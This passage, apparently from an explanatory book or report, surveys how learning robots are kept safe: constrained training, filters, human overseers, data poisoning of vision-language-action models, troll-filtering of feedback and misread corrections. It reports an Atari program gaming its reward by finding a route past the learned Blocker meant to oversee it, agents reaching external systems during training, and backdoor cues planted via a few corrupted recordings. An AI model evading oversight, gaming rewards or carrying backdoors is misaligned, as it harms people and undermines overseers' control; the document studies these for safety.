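Training usually enforces the limit through a penalty that adjusts itself. The learner maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, and after each round the software updates $\lambda$ by

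$$\lambda_{k+1}=\lambda_k+\alpha\,(J_C-d)$$

where $J_C$ is the average cost in that round and $\alpha$ sets the speed of adjustment. The penalty gets heavier as long as the robot exceeds the limit, and lighter when it is below the limit.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied this method to a vision-language-action model. They used a collection of 150,000 simulated indoor scenes and gave the robot three kinds of task: finding an object, picking one up, and fetching one from elsewhere in the home. The robot incurred a cost of 1 for each violation in five categories:

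- getting stuck or repeatedly colliding in a tight corner;
- hitting something it had seen earlier but could no longer see;
- damaging fragile things near its target;
- knocking down something precariously balanced, such as a knife on the edge of a table;
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a hot stove.

They compared the result with FLaRe, an earlier method that used reinforcement learning only to improve task success.

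| Task | Completed, FLaRe | Completed, SafeVLA | Violations per attempt, FLaRe | Violations per attempt, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Fetch an object | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

The SafeVLA policy was also safer in tests with impossible tasks. It averaged 2.2 violations per attempt, while the FLaRe policy averaged about 72, often because it kept bumping into things.

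But eight violations per fetched object would be far too many in a home. Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20 percent of FLaRe's violation count, not at a level a household might accept. None of the five categories of violation involves hitting a person, so the results don't show how the robot would behave around one.

Adding all the violations together can also hide a change for the worse. Total violations fell from 12.0 per attempt with FLaRe to 1.8 with SafeVLA, but violations involving dangerous equipment rose from 0.020 to 0.065. These numbers are small enough that the rise may be due to chance. However, training limited only the total, so the robot could have met the limit by avoiding many harmless bumps while touching the stove more often. Separate limits for each category would prevent this, and the general method allows them.

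The robot also needed dangerous surroundings to learn caution. When it trained in simple one-room scenes without the special hazards, it had 5.0 violations per attempt at finding objects instead of 1.9, and it succeeded less often. Even in the full training, the average cost usually took about a million steps to fall below the limit. At one step per second, a physical robot would need more than 11 days of non-stop practice and would break things during that time.

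In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) try to avoid the weakness of averages by estimating the worst moment still to come. Suppose a robot is moving towards a child 20 centimetres away and needs 50 centimetres to stop. It hasn't touched anyone yet, but it can no longer avoid a collision. Their method trains a second network to recognise such situations. Training improves only the task reward where a safe way forward exists, and only safety elsewhere.

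Across five test environments, the reported safety costs were 57 percent lower than SafeVLA's, and the success rate was 13 percentage points higher. The second network can still be wrong, because it learns from limited data and from another model's ratings of how dangerous each camera image looks. The 57 percent reduction also leaves safety costs above zero.

### How many hours without an injury are enough?

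A robot that has never hurt anyone may simply not have been running for long. If injuries happen independently at a rate of $r$ per hour, the probability of seeing none in $n$ hours is $e^{-rn}$. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5 percent:

$$e^{-rn}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad r=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

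After 1,000 hours without an injury, the true injury rate could still be as high as one per 333 hours. A maker needs about three million injury-free hours to support a claim of less than one injury per million hours.

| Robots in the test | Hours per day for each robot | Time to reach three million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 342 years |
| 100 | 8 | 10 years |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 year |

If one injury happens during the test, the required testing time rises to about 4.7 million hours. The test conditions also have to resemble normal use. A robot folding laundry all night in an empty room would add many hours but little evidence about its safety around children.

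Frequent updates make this harder, since the record applies only to the version of the policy that produced it. With updates as frequent as AgiBot's, no version would run long enough for its record to prove much. To add the hours of successive versions together, the company would need to show that its small updates don't greatly change the probability of a catastrophic action. In the Pong program, that probability kept changing greatly while the program was still learning.

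Near misses can provide evidence sooner than injuries. If one near miss in 1,000 led to an injury, a maker could support a claim of less than one injury per million hours by showing that near misses happen less than once per 1,000 hours. That would take only 3,000 hours without a near miss. But the ratio is hard to know, and it may be quite different for a new policy or in a home with small children.

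### Practising where mistakes do less damage

Robots can safely make their worst mistakes in simulation, where dropping a knife hurts no one and engineers can include dangerous situations that are rare in real life. SafeVLA relies on this kind of practice. Zhang and colleagues also ran their trained policy on a physical two-armed robot and report that it avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation.

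People are much harder to simulate than furniture. Saunders and colleagues explain that people change their strategy in response to a machine, and that nobody knows how to simulate this accurately. One workaround is to simulate pedestrians who never yield, which has the drawbacks already described.

*SafeDojo* (2026) uses a model that predicts future video from the robot's actions, so that the policy can practise on predicted scenes and predicted safety costs. In principle, this lets a robot learn that an action is dangerous without trying it. But the predictions depend on what the model has learned, and a model trained on few examples of people stumbling may not predict that somebody will stumble.

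Practising in an artificial environment protects outsiders only if the learner can't act beyond it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that software agents had reached external systems during training and testing.

Some practice has to happen in the home, because every home has its own awkward drawers and switches. A household could reduce the danger by marking the areas where a robot may practise, and the maker could limit how hard the robot pushes. Nguyen and Kemp (2012), in *Autonomously Learning to Visually Detect Where Manipulation Will Succeed*, show how much a robot can learn from such narrow practice. They used a PR2, a wheeled research robot with two arms, in a house built for testing technology.

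A person chose a device, positioned the robot in front of it and showed it roughly where to start. The robot then practised by itself, for example by repeatedly opening and closing a drawer. It already had the movements and only had to learn where to apply them. After each try, it chose the next spot based on how much it could learn there, so it needed fewer than 150 tries per device. In 110 later trials with six devices, it always succeeded within two attempts. When its first attempt failed, it retrained itself immediately before trying again, which is an early example of live learning.

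This kind of practice seems fairly safe because the robot can change so little. A drawer-opening robot that can only adjust where it pulls is unlikely to learn to shove people. However, it will also never learn a better way of pulling, and Nguyen and Kemp acknowledge that even these limited movements can damage a home. By the earlier calculation, a robot that completes 150 tries without damage could still cause damage in about 2 percent of tries. Marked practice areas also have to stay empty, because a mark on the map doesn't protect a child who wanders in.

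### A person who blocks dangerous actions

A person can watch the robot and stop dangerous actions before they happen. Saunders and colleagues tested this in the same three Atari games, with two of the researchers as overseers. For about four and a half hours, one of them watched a slowed-down game and blocked any action about to cause a catastrophe. The program carried out a safe action instead and received a penalty for its original choice. Afterwards, a neural network called the Blocker, trained to imitate the person's decisions, took over for the rest of the training.

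Programs without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the person and then the Blocker overseeing them, the programs caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In the third game, Road Runner, where the bird must not die on the first level, the death rate fell from 50 to 1 per 10,000 frames.

The best warning for robotics comes from an earlier attempt at Road Runner, in which the program could score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the easy first level. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the program found another. It moved along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there to die. The Blocker had probably been trained on too few examples like this to block it. The program could get past the Blocker without understanding it because it tried so many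 actions that one eventually worked, and the reward made it repeat that one. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training data, which cut the death rate to a twentieth of its previous level.

A household robot could find a gap in the same way if its reward favours speed and its Blocker doesn't recognise, say, a person lying on the floor.

The amount of human work is also a problem. The time needed is

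$$C=t\times\rho\times N$$

where $t$ is the time a person takes to judge one moment, $\rho$ is the number of moments per attempted catastrophe, and $N$ is the number of catastrophes that the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about 4.4 hours. But once the program had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Collecting 120 examples from a program that was already this careful would take about 110 days of non-stop watching. The safer the robot is at the start, the longer it takes to teach a Blocker what danger looks like. Saunders and colleagues suggest deliberately seeking out catastrophes to get more examples, which is reasonable in a simulation but not in somebody's kitchen.

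They also chose only catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment, in games that they could slow down. A person supervising a real robot can't slow down a falling pan, and if the robot has stacked plates badly, the dangerous action may have happened a minute before anybody notices.

Newer systems try to free the person from constantly watching the robot. *UniIntervene++* (2026) uses a learned program to decide when to interrupt the robot and what to do instead, but keeps human takeover as the final safeguard. The interruptions can then become training data, which creates other problems.

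### When a safety filter changes the robot's actions

A safety filter can check every movement without tiring. A common type uses a quantity $h$, such as the distance between the gripper and an obstacle, and limits how quickly $h$ can shrink. Suppose the gripper may approach at no more than $2h$ per second. Its maximum speed is then 20 centimetres per second when it is 10 centimetres from the obstacle, and 2 centimetres per second when it is 1 centimetre away. If the policy commands 50 centimetres per second at 10 centimetres, the filter reduces this to 20. The filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the limit and leaves safe movements unchanged.

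The filter's rule applies at every moment, unlike a limit on the average safety penalty. *VLSA* (2025), which adds such a filter to vision-language-action models, criticises training methods like SafeVLA's for treating safety as a soft objective. But the policy may not choose a suitable next action after the filter corrects it.

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a physical robot arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle in the way each time. The researchers used two policies, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, and ran each combination 20 times. They first trained the policies on demonstrations in which nothing blocked the path. The arm hit the obstacle in every run without the filter and in none with it, but π0.5 almost never finished its tasks when the filter was on.

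| Policy and task | No filter: completed, with a collision | Filter, ordinary demonstrations | Filter, varied paths | Filter, detours around obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The filter pushes the arm away from the path in the recordings, so here the safeguard itself causes the distribution shift.

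The last two columns show the remedy Huang and colleagues used, which kept the number of demonstrations the same but made them more varied. In one version, people took curved or sideways paths to the target with no obstacle present. In the other, they went over or around an obstacle. Both versions gave the policy some training data from the places where the filter might push it. The curved and sideways paths are especially useful because the demonstrators didn't have to know the hazard in advance.

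The robot still needed the filter despite the improvement. Without it, π0.5 avoided collisions in the sponge task in only 80 percent of runs after training on varied paths, and 65 percent after training on detours. With unfamiliar obstacles, the figures were 50 and 35 percent. This supports using both the filter to prevent collisions and the demonstrations to teach the robot how to carry on afterwards.

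The main table includes 240 filtered runs without a collision, a good result but still compatible with a collision in about 1.2 percent of runs. The filter checked only for contact between the end of the arm and an obstacle that its camera had detected. It would not have stopped the elbow from hitting someone, or the gripper from toppling a bottle onto them. The obstacles stood on a table, whereas people can step into the robot's path after it has chosen one. A slow filter can increase this risk. Li and colleagues warn that even a correct decision may come too late, and a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 10 centimetres during a delay of a tenth of a second.

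If a filter corrects a dangerous movement while the robot is still learning, and the robot then receives its usual reward, training may reinforce the original dangerous command. The robot would look safe while the filter worked, but become dangerous if a camera failed or an engineer loosened the filter's rule. In the Atari experiments, the program received a penalty whenever the person or the Blocker had to step in, so training discouraged the blocked actions. Makers could do the same with a filter, and check that it has to act less often as training continues.

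## Can people teach a robot bad behaviour on purpose?

Most people in the examples so far wanted the robots they taught to do well. But a system that learns from anyone who interacts with it can also learn from people who want it to misbehave. The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot with no body.

### What Tay learned and what it only repeated

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot meant to write like a 19-year-old American, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would get smarter as more people talked to it, and would record conversations to tailor its speech to individuals. Within hours, it was posting racist and sexist messages. Microsoft withdrew it after 16 hours and more than 96,000 posts, or about 100 a minute, which was far too many for staff to check in advance.

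Two days later, Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability (*Learning from Tay's introduction*, 2016). It said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) attributes the apology to Peter Lee, the company's head of research.

Many of Tay's offensive posts required no learning, because users told it to repeat what they wrote and it did. It is not publicly known whether Microsoft built in this repeat command or Tay picked it up from users.

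Other posts did more than repeat what users had written. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes Tay as first parroting users and later generating offensive messages of its own. This looks more like learning, but not necessarily from the trolls. Microsoft had trained Tay on public data before the launch, and the Holocaust answer could have come from that data instead. Asking a copy saved before the launch the same question would help settle this, but Microsoft never published the system.

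Some of Tay's behaviour did not come from learning. It gave safe, prepared answers about certain sensitive topics, which suggests that its designers had written a rule for them. It also gave almost identical replies about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video-game world, and some journalists suspected that staff were editing them. On 30 March, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during a test, and, probably because of a fault, it got stuck telling people several times a second that they were too fast and should take a rest.

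### The children who bullied a robot

People can also treat a robot badly without teaching it anything. Researchers in Japan sent a remotely operated robot, Robovie 2, around a shopping complex in Osaka. When somebody blocked its path, it politely asked them to step aside, and if they didn't, it went the other way. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, children often blocked it on purpose, especially in groups without adults. Some then hit and kicked it. One child called it an idiot eight times, and a couple of times a child hit its head with a bottle.

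The researchers also interviewed children who had done this. Seventy-four percent described the robot as human-like and 13 percent as machine-like, and half believed their behaviour was stressful or painful for it. Making a robot seem more alive may therefore do little to protect it from children.

Dražen Brščić and colleagues used their observations to build a statistical model of when abuse happens. It calculates the probability of abuse from how long an interaction has lasted, how crowded the area is, and whether the people nearby are taller or shorter than 1.4 metres. The risk is high when children are together and no adult is near. When the calculated risk is high, the robot heads for a busier area or a taller person, so that an adult is around to intervene. The researchers reported that this reduced abuse in the real mall.

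The robot did not learn bad behaviour, such as hitting or insulting people, from the children who abused it, and it had no training process through which it could have learned it. The children influenced the robot only because the researchers analysed their behaviour and then programmed the robot to escape.

The escape behaviour makes the robot avoid short people, most of whom are harmless. Suppose that 20 out of every 1,000 children in a mall would bother a robot. A robot that avoided all 1,000 would avoid 980 who had done nothing wrong. The actual model is more selective, since a child standing beside a parent adds little risk. But a system that measures height would treat two polite ten-year-olds on their own much like two bullies. Many wheelchair users and some short adults are also under 1.4 metres, so they will get less help from a robot whose job is to give directions. The robot also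 uses tall strangers for protection without their agreement.

A learning robot could pick up the same habit by itself. If it lost reward whenever someone blocked its path, and children blocked it more often than adults did, it would get more reward by steering away from short people. This habit would be harder to discover than the Osaka rule, because no line of code would refer to height.

### A few bad recordings among hundreds

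Someone can try to change a robot's policy deliberately by corrupting its training data. Li and colleagues warn that makers often tune vision-language-action models on demonstrations from varied and possibly unvetted sources.

Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, tested how little corrupted data it takes to teach a robot bad behaviour. Their physical robot arm had to pick up a Lego brick and put it on a black square. They trained three versions of a small open-source model on the same 320 normal recordings, with zero, one or three corrupted recordings added. The corrupted recordings linked a cue to useless behaviour.

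| Corrupted recordings | Success without the cue | Success with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% |

With three corrupted recordings, the arm moved to a fixed position and stayed there in all 90 attempts that included the cue. But the clean version (first row) also did worse with the cue present, presumably because the cue was unfamiliar, so corruption explains only part of the drop from 50 percent. The experiment covered just one task and one model, and the robot stopped working but didn't hurt anyone.

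Imitation learning matches the mix of actions in each kind of situation. In the earlier stop-sign example, a habit shown by 1 percent of drivers would therefore appear about 1 percent of the time. The three corrupted recordings were only 0.9 percent of the 323 in total, but no others contained the cue, so they made up all of the data for that situation. They hardly change the average loss or performance on ordinary tests.

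Engineers can't fix this by making training ignore rare examples, because useful examples can be just as rare. The training data may include only three recordings of a child's hand near the gripper, and the policy should learn from all of them.

In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that they redirected four models to a different task in 78 percent of simulated trials after corrupting 1 percent of the demonstrations. But their method assumes that the attacker also controls the training.

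### Filtering out the trolls

Corrupted feedback can do similar damage. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a program that learned from users' labels to tell safe messages from toxic ones. The program misclassified 4 percent of its test messages when all the users were honest, and 31 percent when half were trolls who mislabelled 80 percent of their messages.

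The researchers' defence was to check users against each other. They split the training messages into several parts, trained a model on all but one part, and used it to predict the labels in the part they had left out. They repeated this for each part. A label that disagreed with the prediction was suspicious, and so was a user whose labels often disagreed. One version of the filter combines both signals into a trust score for each message:

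$$\text{score}=\alpha f+(1-\alpha)\,g$$

Here $f$ is the probability that the model gives to the user's label, $g$ is the average of $f$ over the same user's other messages, and $\alpha$ sets how much the single message counts. Suppose $\alpha=0.5$ and two users each submit a label with $f=0.4$. If the first user's other labels average 0.9 and the second user's average 0.2, the two labels score 0.65 and 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter keeps the first label and discards the second, even though the model gives both the same probability.

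The version that worked best overall discarded the most suspicious users and then removed suspicious messages from everyone else. The table shows its error rates.

| Users | No filter | Filter | All troll data removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only honest users | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Half trolls who usually give the wrong label | 31% | 12% | 8% |
| Half trolls who call everything safe | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| Half trolls who call everything unsafe | 22% | 10% | 5% |
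| Half trolls who send only subtly toxic messages and call them safe | 21% | 28% | 5% |

The filter helped a lot against the first three kinds of troll, but it made the last kind more damaging. Of the six filters Ju and colleagues tried, five made this case worse, and the other did no better than no filter. They suspect one reason is the lack of correctly labelled examples of subtle toxicity. Without those, the model that checks the labels also learns from the trolls.

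The filter also removed a lot of good data. Against the ordinary trolls, only 54 percent of what it removed was really troll data.

A population in which half the users are trolls is a severe test. In conversations with BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot from Meta, paid reviewers judged 31 percent of people's messages to be of poor quality and 42 percent of those, or about 13 percent of all messages, to be rude or inappropriate. On this data too, a filter that considered the user's other messages did better than one that judged each message alone. But Ju and colleagues expect trolls to behave differently from place to place, and point to the contrast between Tay and Xiaoice, a similar Microsoft chatbot in China that had talked to millions of people.

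Robots that learn by reinforcement can use the same idea. Yamagata and McConville (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, had a program estimate each trainer's reliability while it learned, and report that it still learned well when some trainers were adversarial. A standard way to use such estimates is to give a trainer who is right with probability $c$ a weight of

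$$w=\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

A trainer who is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.4, so the first can outvote five trainers like the second. A trainer who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. One who is right only 10 percent of the time gets −2.2, so the robot can learn from someone who usually lies by doing the opposite of what they teach.

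But the robot has to estimate $c$, and if it only compares trainers with each other, it has to assume that most of them are honest. If six out of ten trainers lie in the same way, the four honest ones will seem unreliable. The same problem can arise in a home where two children mislead the robot and one parent doesn't. The maker can get around this by including some situations in which the maker knows the right answer, or by having the robot trust the owner more than others, though the owner may be the one teaching it bad behaviour.

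### Limits and reviews

Limiting each user's influence is simpler, since nobody has to work out who is lying. Suppose 99 people each give a robot maker five ratings, and a troll gives 505, about half of the total. If the maker counts at most ten ratings per person, the troll's share falls to about 2 percent. To get back to half, the troll would need about 50 accounts, which is easy if accounts are free but expensive if each one must be tied to a purchased robot.

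A limit of ten recordings per person would not stop the kind of corruption that Bühler and Schutera tested, which involved only three corrupted recordings. The limit also reduces the influence of unusually dedicated honest teachers. Separate policies for each user, like Cobot's, would protect most other people from a troll's lessons, but not visitors to the troll's home.

Reviewing the recordings before retraining gives people a chance to catch what the automatic methods miss, and it may be practical even for a large collection. Bühler and Schutera describe a community collection of 481 robot datasets with 10.6 million frames. At 30 frames per second, one person could watch all of it in about 98 hours. Bühler and Schutera note that nobody knows the smallest number of corrupted recordings an auditor could detect, or how that number changes as collections grow.

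Software could help screen the recordings used for training. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) describes a method that estimates how much each recorded movement helps a policy reproduce a small set of trusted demonstrations. In simulation and on physical robots, it filtered out poor recordings, such as failed attempts, and the policies trained on the rest performed much better. These results don't show how well the method would work against deliberate sabotage, which is harder to find than a failed attempt.

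Makers need to test the new version before release, but testing is not enough, since a tester who never used the cue in the Lego experiment would have seen no difference. If makers also recorded who supplied each demonstration, they could retrain the policy without a suspect's contributions.

### When an honest teacher looks like a troll

All the methods that search for unusual teachers risk discarding feedback from people who are unusual for good reasons. For example, most of a robot's users may be happy for it to pass 30 centimetres away, while a woman who walks unsteadily scolds it every time. Her ratings disagree with nearly everyone else's, so a filter may discard them, even though she is the most likely to get hurt.

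Honest people who teach in unusual ways can easily outnumber trolls. Suppose 1,000 people teach a robot, of whom 20 are trolls and 50 are honest but unusual. A filter that removes 80 percent of both groups removes 16 trolls and 40 honest people, so 71 percent of the people it removes are honest.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues found this problem in real data in *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025). In one of their two datasets, 123 people had rated chatbot conversations for harmful content, and quality checks had identified 19 of them as spammers, people who answer without doing the task properly. The researchers tried to find the spammers from their ratings alone, using three common methods, but these often removed honest people who disagreed with the majority. The methods worked best when they removed fewer than 5 percent of the raters, which here means at most six people, so at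 least 13 of the 19 spammers would stay.

Most spammers gave ratings that looked like everybody else's. The ones who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, so they were less random than honest raters. A robot that judges its teachers by their consistency could therefore trust a troll who presses "good" every time. In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (2025), learning programs that could choose between teachers strongly preferred a consistent, cautious one to one who offered higher rewards. That may be a good choice when the consistent teacher cares about safety.

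One remedy is to allow a question to have more than one right answer. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) estimates a separate answer for each group of people and treats someone as unreliable only if they often disagree with their own group. In simulations with 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, this method recovered most of the minority's opinions, while older methods lost more of them as the two groups disagreed more. The new method was still less accurate for the minority, because it had less data on them. It also needs to know who belongs to which group, and the woman who walks unsteadily may be the only such person in her household, but a robot could ask her why she objects.

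Filtering demonstrations to improve a robot's success rate can also remove safe ones. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to distinguish a robot's successes from its failures during practice, then removed demonstrations that resembled the failures. This raised success rates by 15 to 35 percentage points. The method is meant to remove strategies that are rare in the data as well as unreliable ones, because a policy often performs rare strategies badly. But moving a knife out of the way before starting a task may be a rare strategy. If the robot often fumbles the knife, the classifier could discard the safest demonstrations, and the success rate would go up.

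Makers could reduce the harm by treating complaints and approval differently. In Ju and colleagues' experiment, trolls who called everything safe did about as much damage as trolls who called everything unsafe, because the error rate counted both mistakes equally. In a home, a false complaint makes the robot move more slowly or stay farther away, while false approval could make it dangerous. So a robot might become more cautious when any one person objects, but need agreement from several people or a review by its maker before it learns to move faster or closer.

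If a robot learns from complaints, trolls could make it less useful by complaining for fun, much as children in Osaka did to a robot by standing in front of it. A family can talk to a child who keeps doing this. In a shopping mall, the maker would probably have to limit how many complaints the robot counts from each person, and anyone who objects every time would soon reach that limit.

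## What happens when corrections are misread or shared between robots?

People who correct a robot honestly can still teach it the wrong thing. When someone pushes the robot's arm aside, says "stop" or takes over the controls, the software has to infer what the person wanted, and a wrong inference changes how the robot behaves afterwards. If the maker shares what one robot has learned with other robots, the mistake can also affect people in other homes and workplaces.

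### What a push tells a robot

Most robot arms treat a push as a disturbance. They give way like a spring, then return to their planned path when the person lets go. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) argues that people often push a robot because it is doing the job wrong, so the robot should change how it does the rest of the job.

Their software gives each possible path a cost and chooses the cheapest. The cost is a sum of features, which are measurable aspects of the job such as a cup's height above the table, each multiplied by a weight $\theta$. When someone pushes the arm, the software bends the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push and compares the two paths. In its simplest form, the update to each weight is

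$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha\,(\Phi_{\text{pushed}}-\Phi_{\text{planned}})$$

where $\Phi$ is the feature's value for a path and $\alpha$ sets how much the robot learns from one push. A downward push makes $\Phi_{\text{pushed}}$ smaller for height, so the weight on height goes up and the robot keeps the cup lower from then on. In a user study with a seven-jointed arm, people managed to teach the robot this way and preferred it to one that didn't learn.

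The lesson also carries over to new places. If someone pushes the robot closer to one table, it will move closer to a second table too. Unintended lessons carry over in the same way. Someone lowering a cup may accidentally twist it, so Losey and colleagues update only the feature the person was most likely trying to change.

Words can be just as ambiguous. *When Human Corrections Travel* (Subbaraju, Zaland and Bhuyan, 2026) points out that "move left" might mean that the robot should avoid a hand, clear an obstacle or suit the speaker's taste. A takeover gives the robot more information, because its timing suggests when things went wrong and the person's movements show a better way to continue. But it doesn't explain why the person stepped in.

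### Pushing the arm away from a laptop

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that carries a cup of coffee over a laptop until someone pushes its arm away. Suppose the software has no feature for laptops and can adjust only the weight on height. The person pushes the arm 30 centimetres sideways and accidentally lifts it by 5 centimetres. The formula leaves out the sideways movement. If the weight on height was 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the new weight is $1-0.1\times5=0.5$.

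After three such pushes the weight is −0.5, so the robot now carries cups high. It still crosses the laptop, and any spilled coffee has further to fall. It also carries cups too high everywhere else in the house. These numbers are made up, but researchers have seen the same kind of mistake on a physical arm. In an example from *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a person pushed the arm to keep a cup upright. The robot had no feature for the cup's angle, so it changed the weight on height instead, and its path began to oscillate.

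Their remedy is to estimate how well any known feature explains the push, and to learn less when none does. Somebody who wants the cup higher will probably push upwards, so a hard sideways push that happens to raise the cup is likely to be about something else. The software calculates its confidence as

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2)}$$

where $u$ is the person's push, $u^*$ is the gentlest push that would have changed the known feature by the same amount, $k$ is the number of joints, and $\lambda$ reflects how much people dislike effort. Take $k=7$ and $\lambda=1$, and suppose 2 units of force would have been enough to raise the cup by 5 centimetres. If the person pushed with 10 units, mostly sideways, the confidence is 0.04. If they pushed almost straight up with 2.2 units, it is 4.2.

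The software converts this confidence into a probability that a known feature explains the push, then multiplies the update by that probability. With a probability of 0.1, the weight on height in the laptop example would fall from 1 to 0.95 instead of to 0.5.

Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people, who corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. In the half of the tasks where the robot lacked the relevant feature, a robot that estimated its confidence ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that learned fully from every push. In the other tasks, the two did not differ significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning from the robot that estimated its confidence, such as effects of their own corrections that they had to undo.

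The participants were all aged 18 to 30, and ten of the 12 had a technical background. The researchers also showed them exactly which path to teach, whereas somebody at home may push the robot with only a vague idea of what they want. A robot that ignores pushes it can't explain will also keep carrying coffee over the laptop after someone tries to correct it.

The method can also assign high confidence to a wrong interpretation. In another test, people guided the arm to keep the cup away from their own bodies, but the robot had no feature for that. Some of their paths also happened to stay clear of a laptop, and the software inferred that they wanted to protect the laptop. With no laptop on the table, nothing the robot had learned from this would make it keep hot coffee away from people.

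### Asking what the person meant

A robot that can't explain a push could ask for help. In the laptop example, Bobu and colleagues have the person start with the arm above the laptop and guide it outwards until the distance feels comfortable, then repeat this from a few other directions. A small neural network learns a new feature from these movements, on the assumption that every position is better than the ones before it. A single movement with 101 recorded positions gives 5,050 such comparisons, so a few movements supply a lot of training data. The robot then returns to the original push and uses it to set the weight on the new feature. In their experiments, what the robot learned this way carried over better to new situations, and took much less human effort, than learning from demonstrations of the whole job.

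Another option is to do without a list of features. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), a robot that did this outperformed two feature-based methods on a laptop task and a cup task when it knew only the distance to the goal in advance. When the robots started with all the right features, the feature-based methods generally did as well or better.

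Vision-language-action models usually have no such list either. This gives them more ways to represent what a person wants, but also more ways to misinterpret a correction. Bobu and colleagues point out that a very flexible model can nearly always fit some explanation to a single correction. Ruling out the wrong explanations would take many varied corrections.

### Learning from takeovers

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, use takeovers to decide which recordings matter most. A person watches the robot work and takes over when it seems about to fail. The researchers then raise the share of takeovers in the training data to 50 percent. They discard the 15 robot actions before each takeover, about two seconds' worth, because those probably caused the trouble. For 1,000 recorded moments, the calculation might look like this:

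| Kind of recording | Moments | Share before | Share in training | Weight of each moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 200 | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Robot working alone | 700 | 70% | 30% | 0.43 |
| Just before a takeover | 50 | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Takeovers | 50 | 5% | 50% | 10 |

After three rounds of work and retraining, success rates were 8 percent higher in simulation and 27 percent higher on physical robots than with the best earlier methods, and the robots needed less help.

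The weighting assumes that the person reacts quickly and handles the robot well. If an arm starts swinging towards a vase four seconds before anyone reacts, the first two seconds count as good behaviour. In the table, a careless takeover would count ten times as much as an ordinary demonstration. Each task also had only one human operator, whose skill and tolerance for risk may have affected the results.

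Liu and colleagues measured successes and the share of time that a person was in control, but neither is specifically a measure of safety. Takeovers may become rarer because the robot is safer, or because the operator has started to trust it or stopped paying attention. A count of collisions or a record of contact forces would help distinguish these explanations.

Methods from 2026 learn from takeovers much faster. Many vision-language-action models start with random numbers, called noise, and refine them step by step into a movement. *UniSteer* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the large model unchanged and trains a small network to choose the noise. When a person takes over, the software runs the refinement backwards to find the noise that would have produced the person's movement, then trains the small network to choose it. The network also learns by reinforcement from the robot's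 successes and failures.

Across four tasks, including picking up a spoon and folding a towel, average success rose from 20 to 90 percent after about 66 minutes of training per task. Reinforcement learning without takeovers reached 55 percent, and DAgger reached 60 percent. Lu and colleagues measured only success rate, not safety.

A bad correction could in principle steer the robot into any movement, including a dangerous one, even though the large model itself is unchanged. Lu and colleagues prove that, under certain mathematical assumptions, some starting noise will make the model produce any given movement.

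*OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) tries to learn why a person took control of the robot. The person describes the problem in words, and another model writes a rule that specifies when the correction applies and what to avoid, such as moving a mug too close to a coffee machine's steam handle while putting the mug down. The software checks that the rule would have applied before the takeover and that it rates the person's movements as better than the robot's. Afterwards, the robot considers several possible movements and picks the one that best follows the rule.

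With three to six corrections per task, average progress through three tasks on a physical robot rose from 35.1 to 61.0 percent. Bahety and colleagues also ran a small safety test in simulation. After a single correction about the steam handle, they steered the robot towards the handle in ten new scenes, and it avoided a collision every time. This is encouraging, but ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of about 26 percent, and the test didn't involve people.

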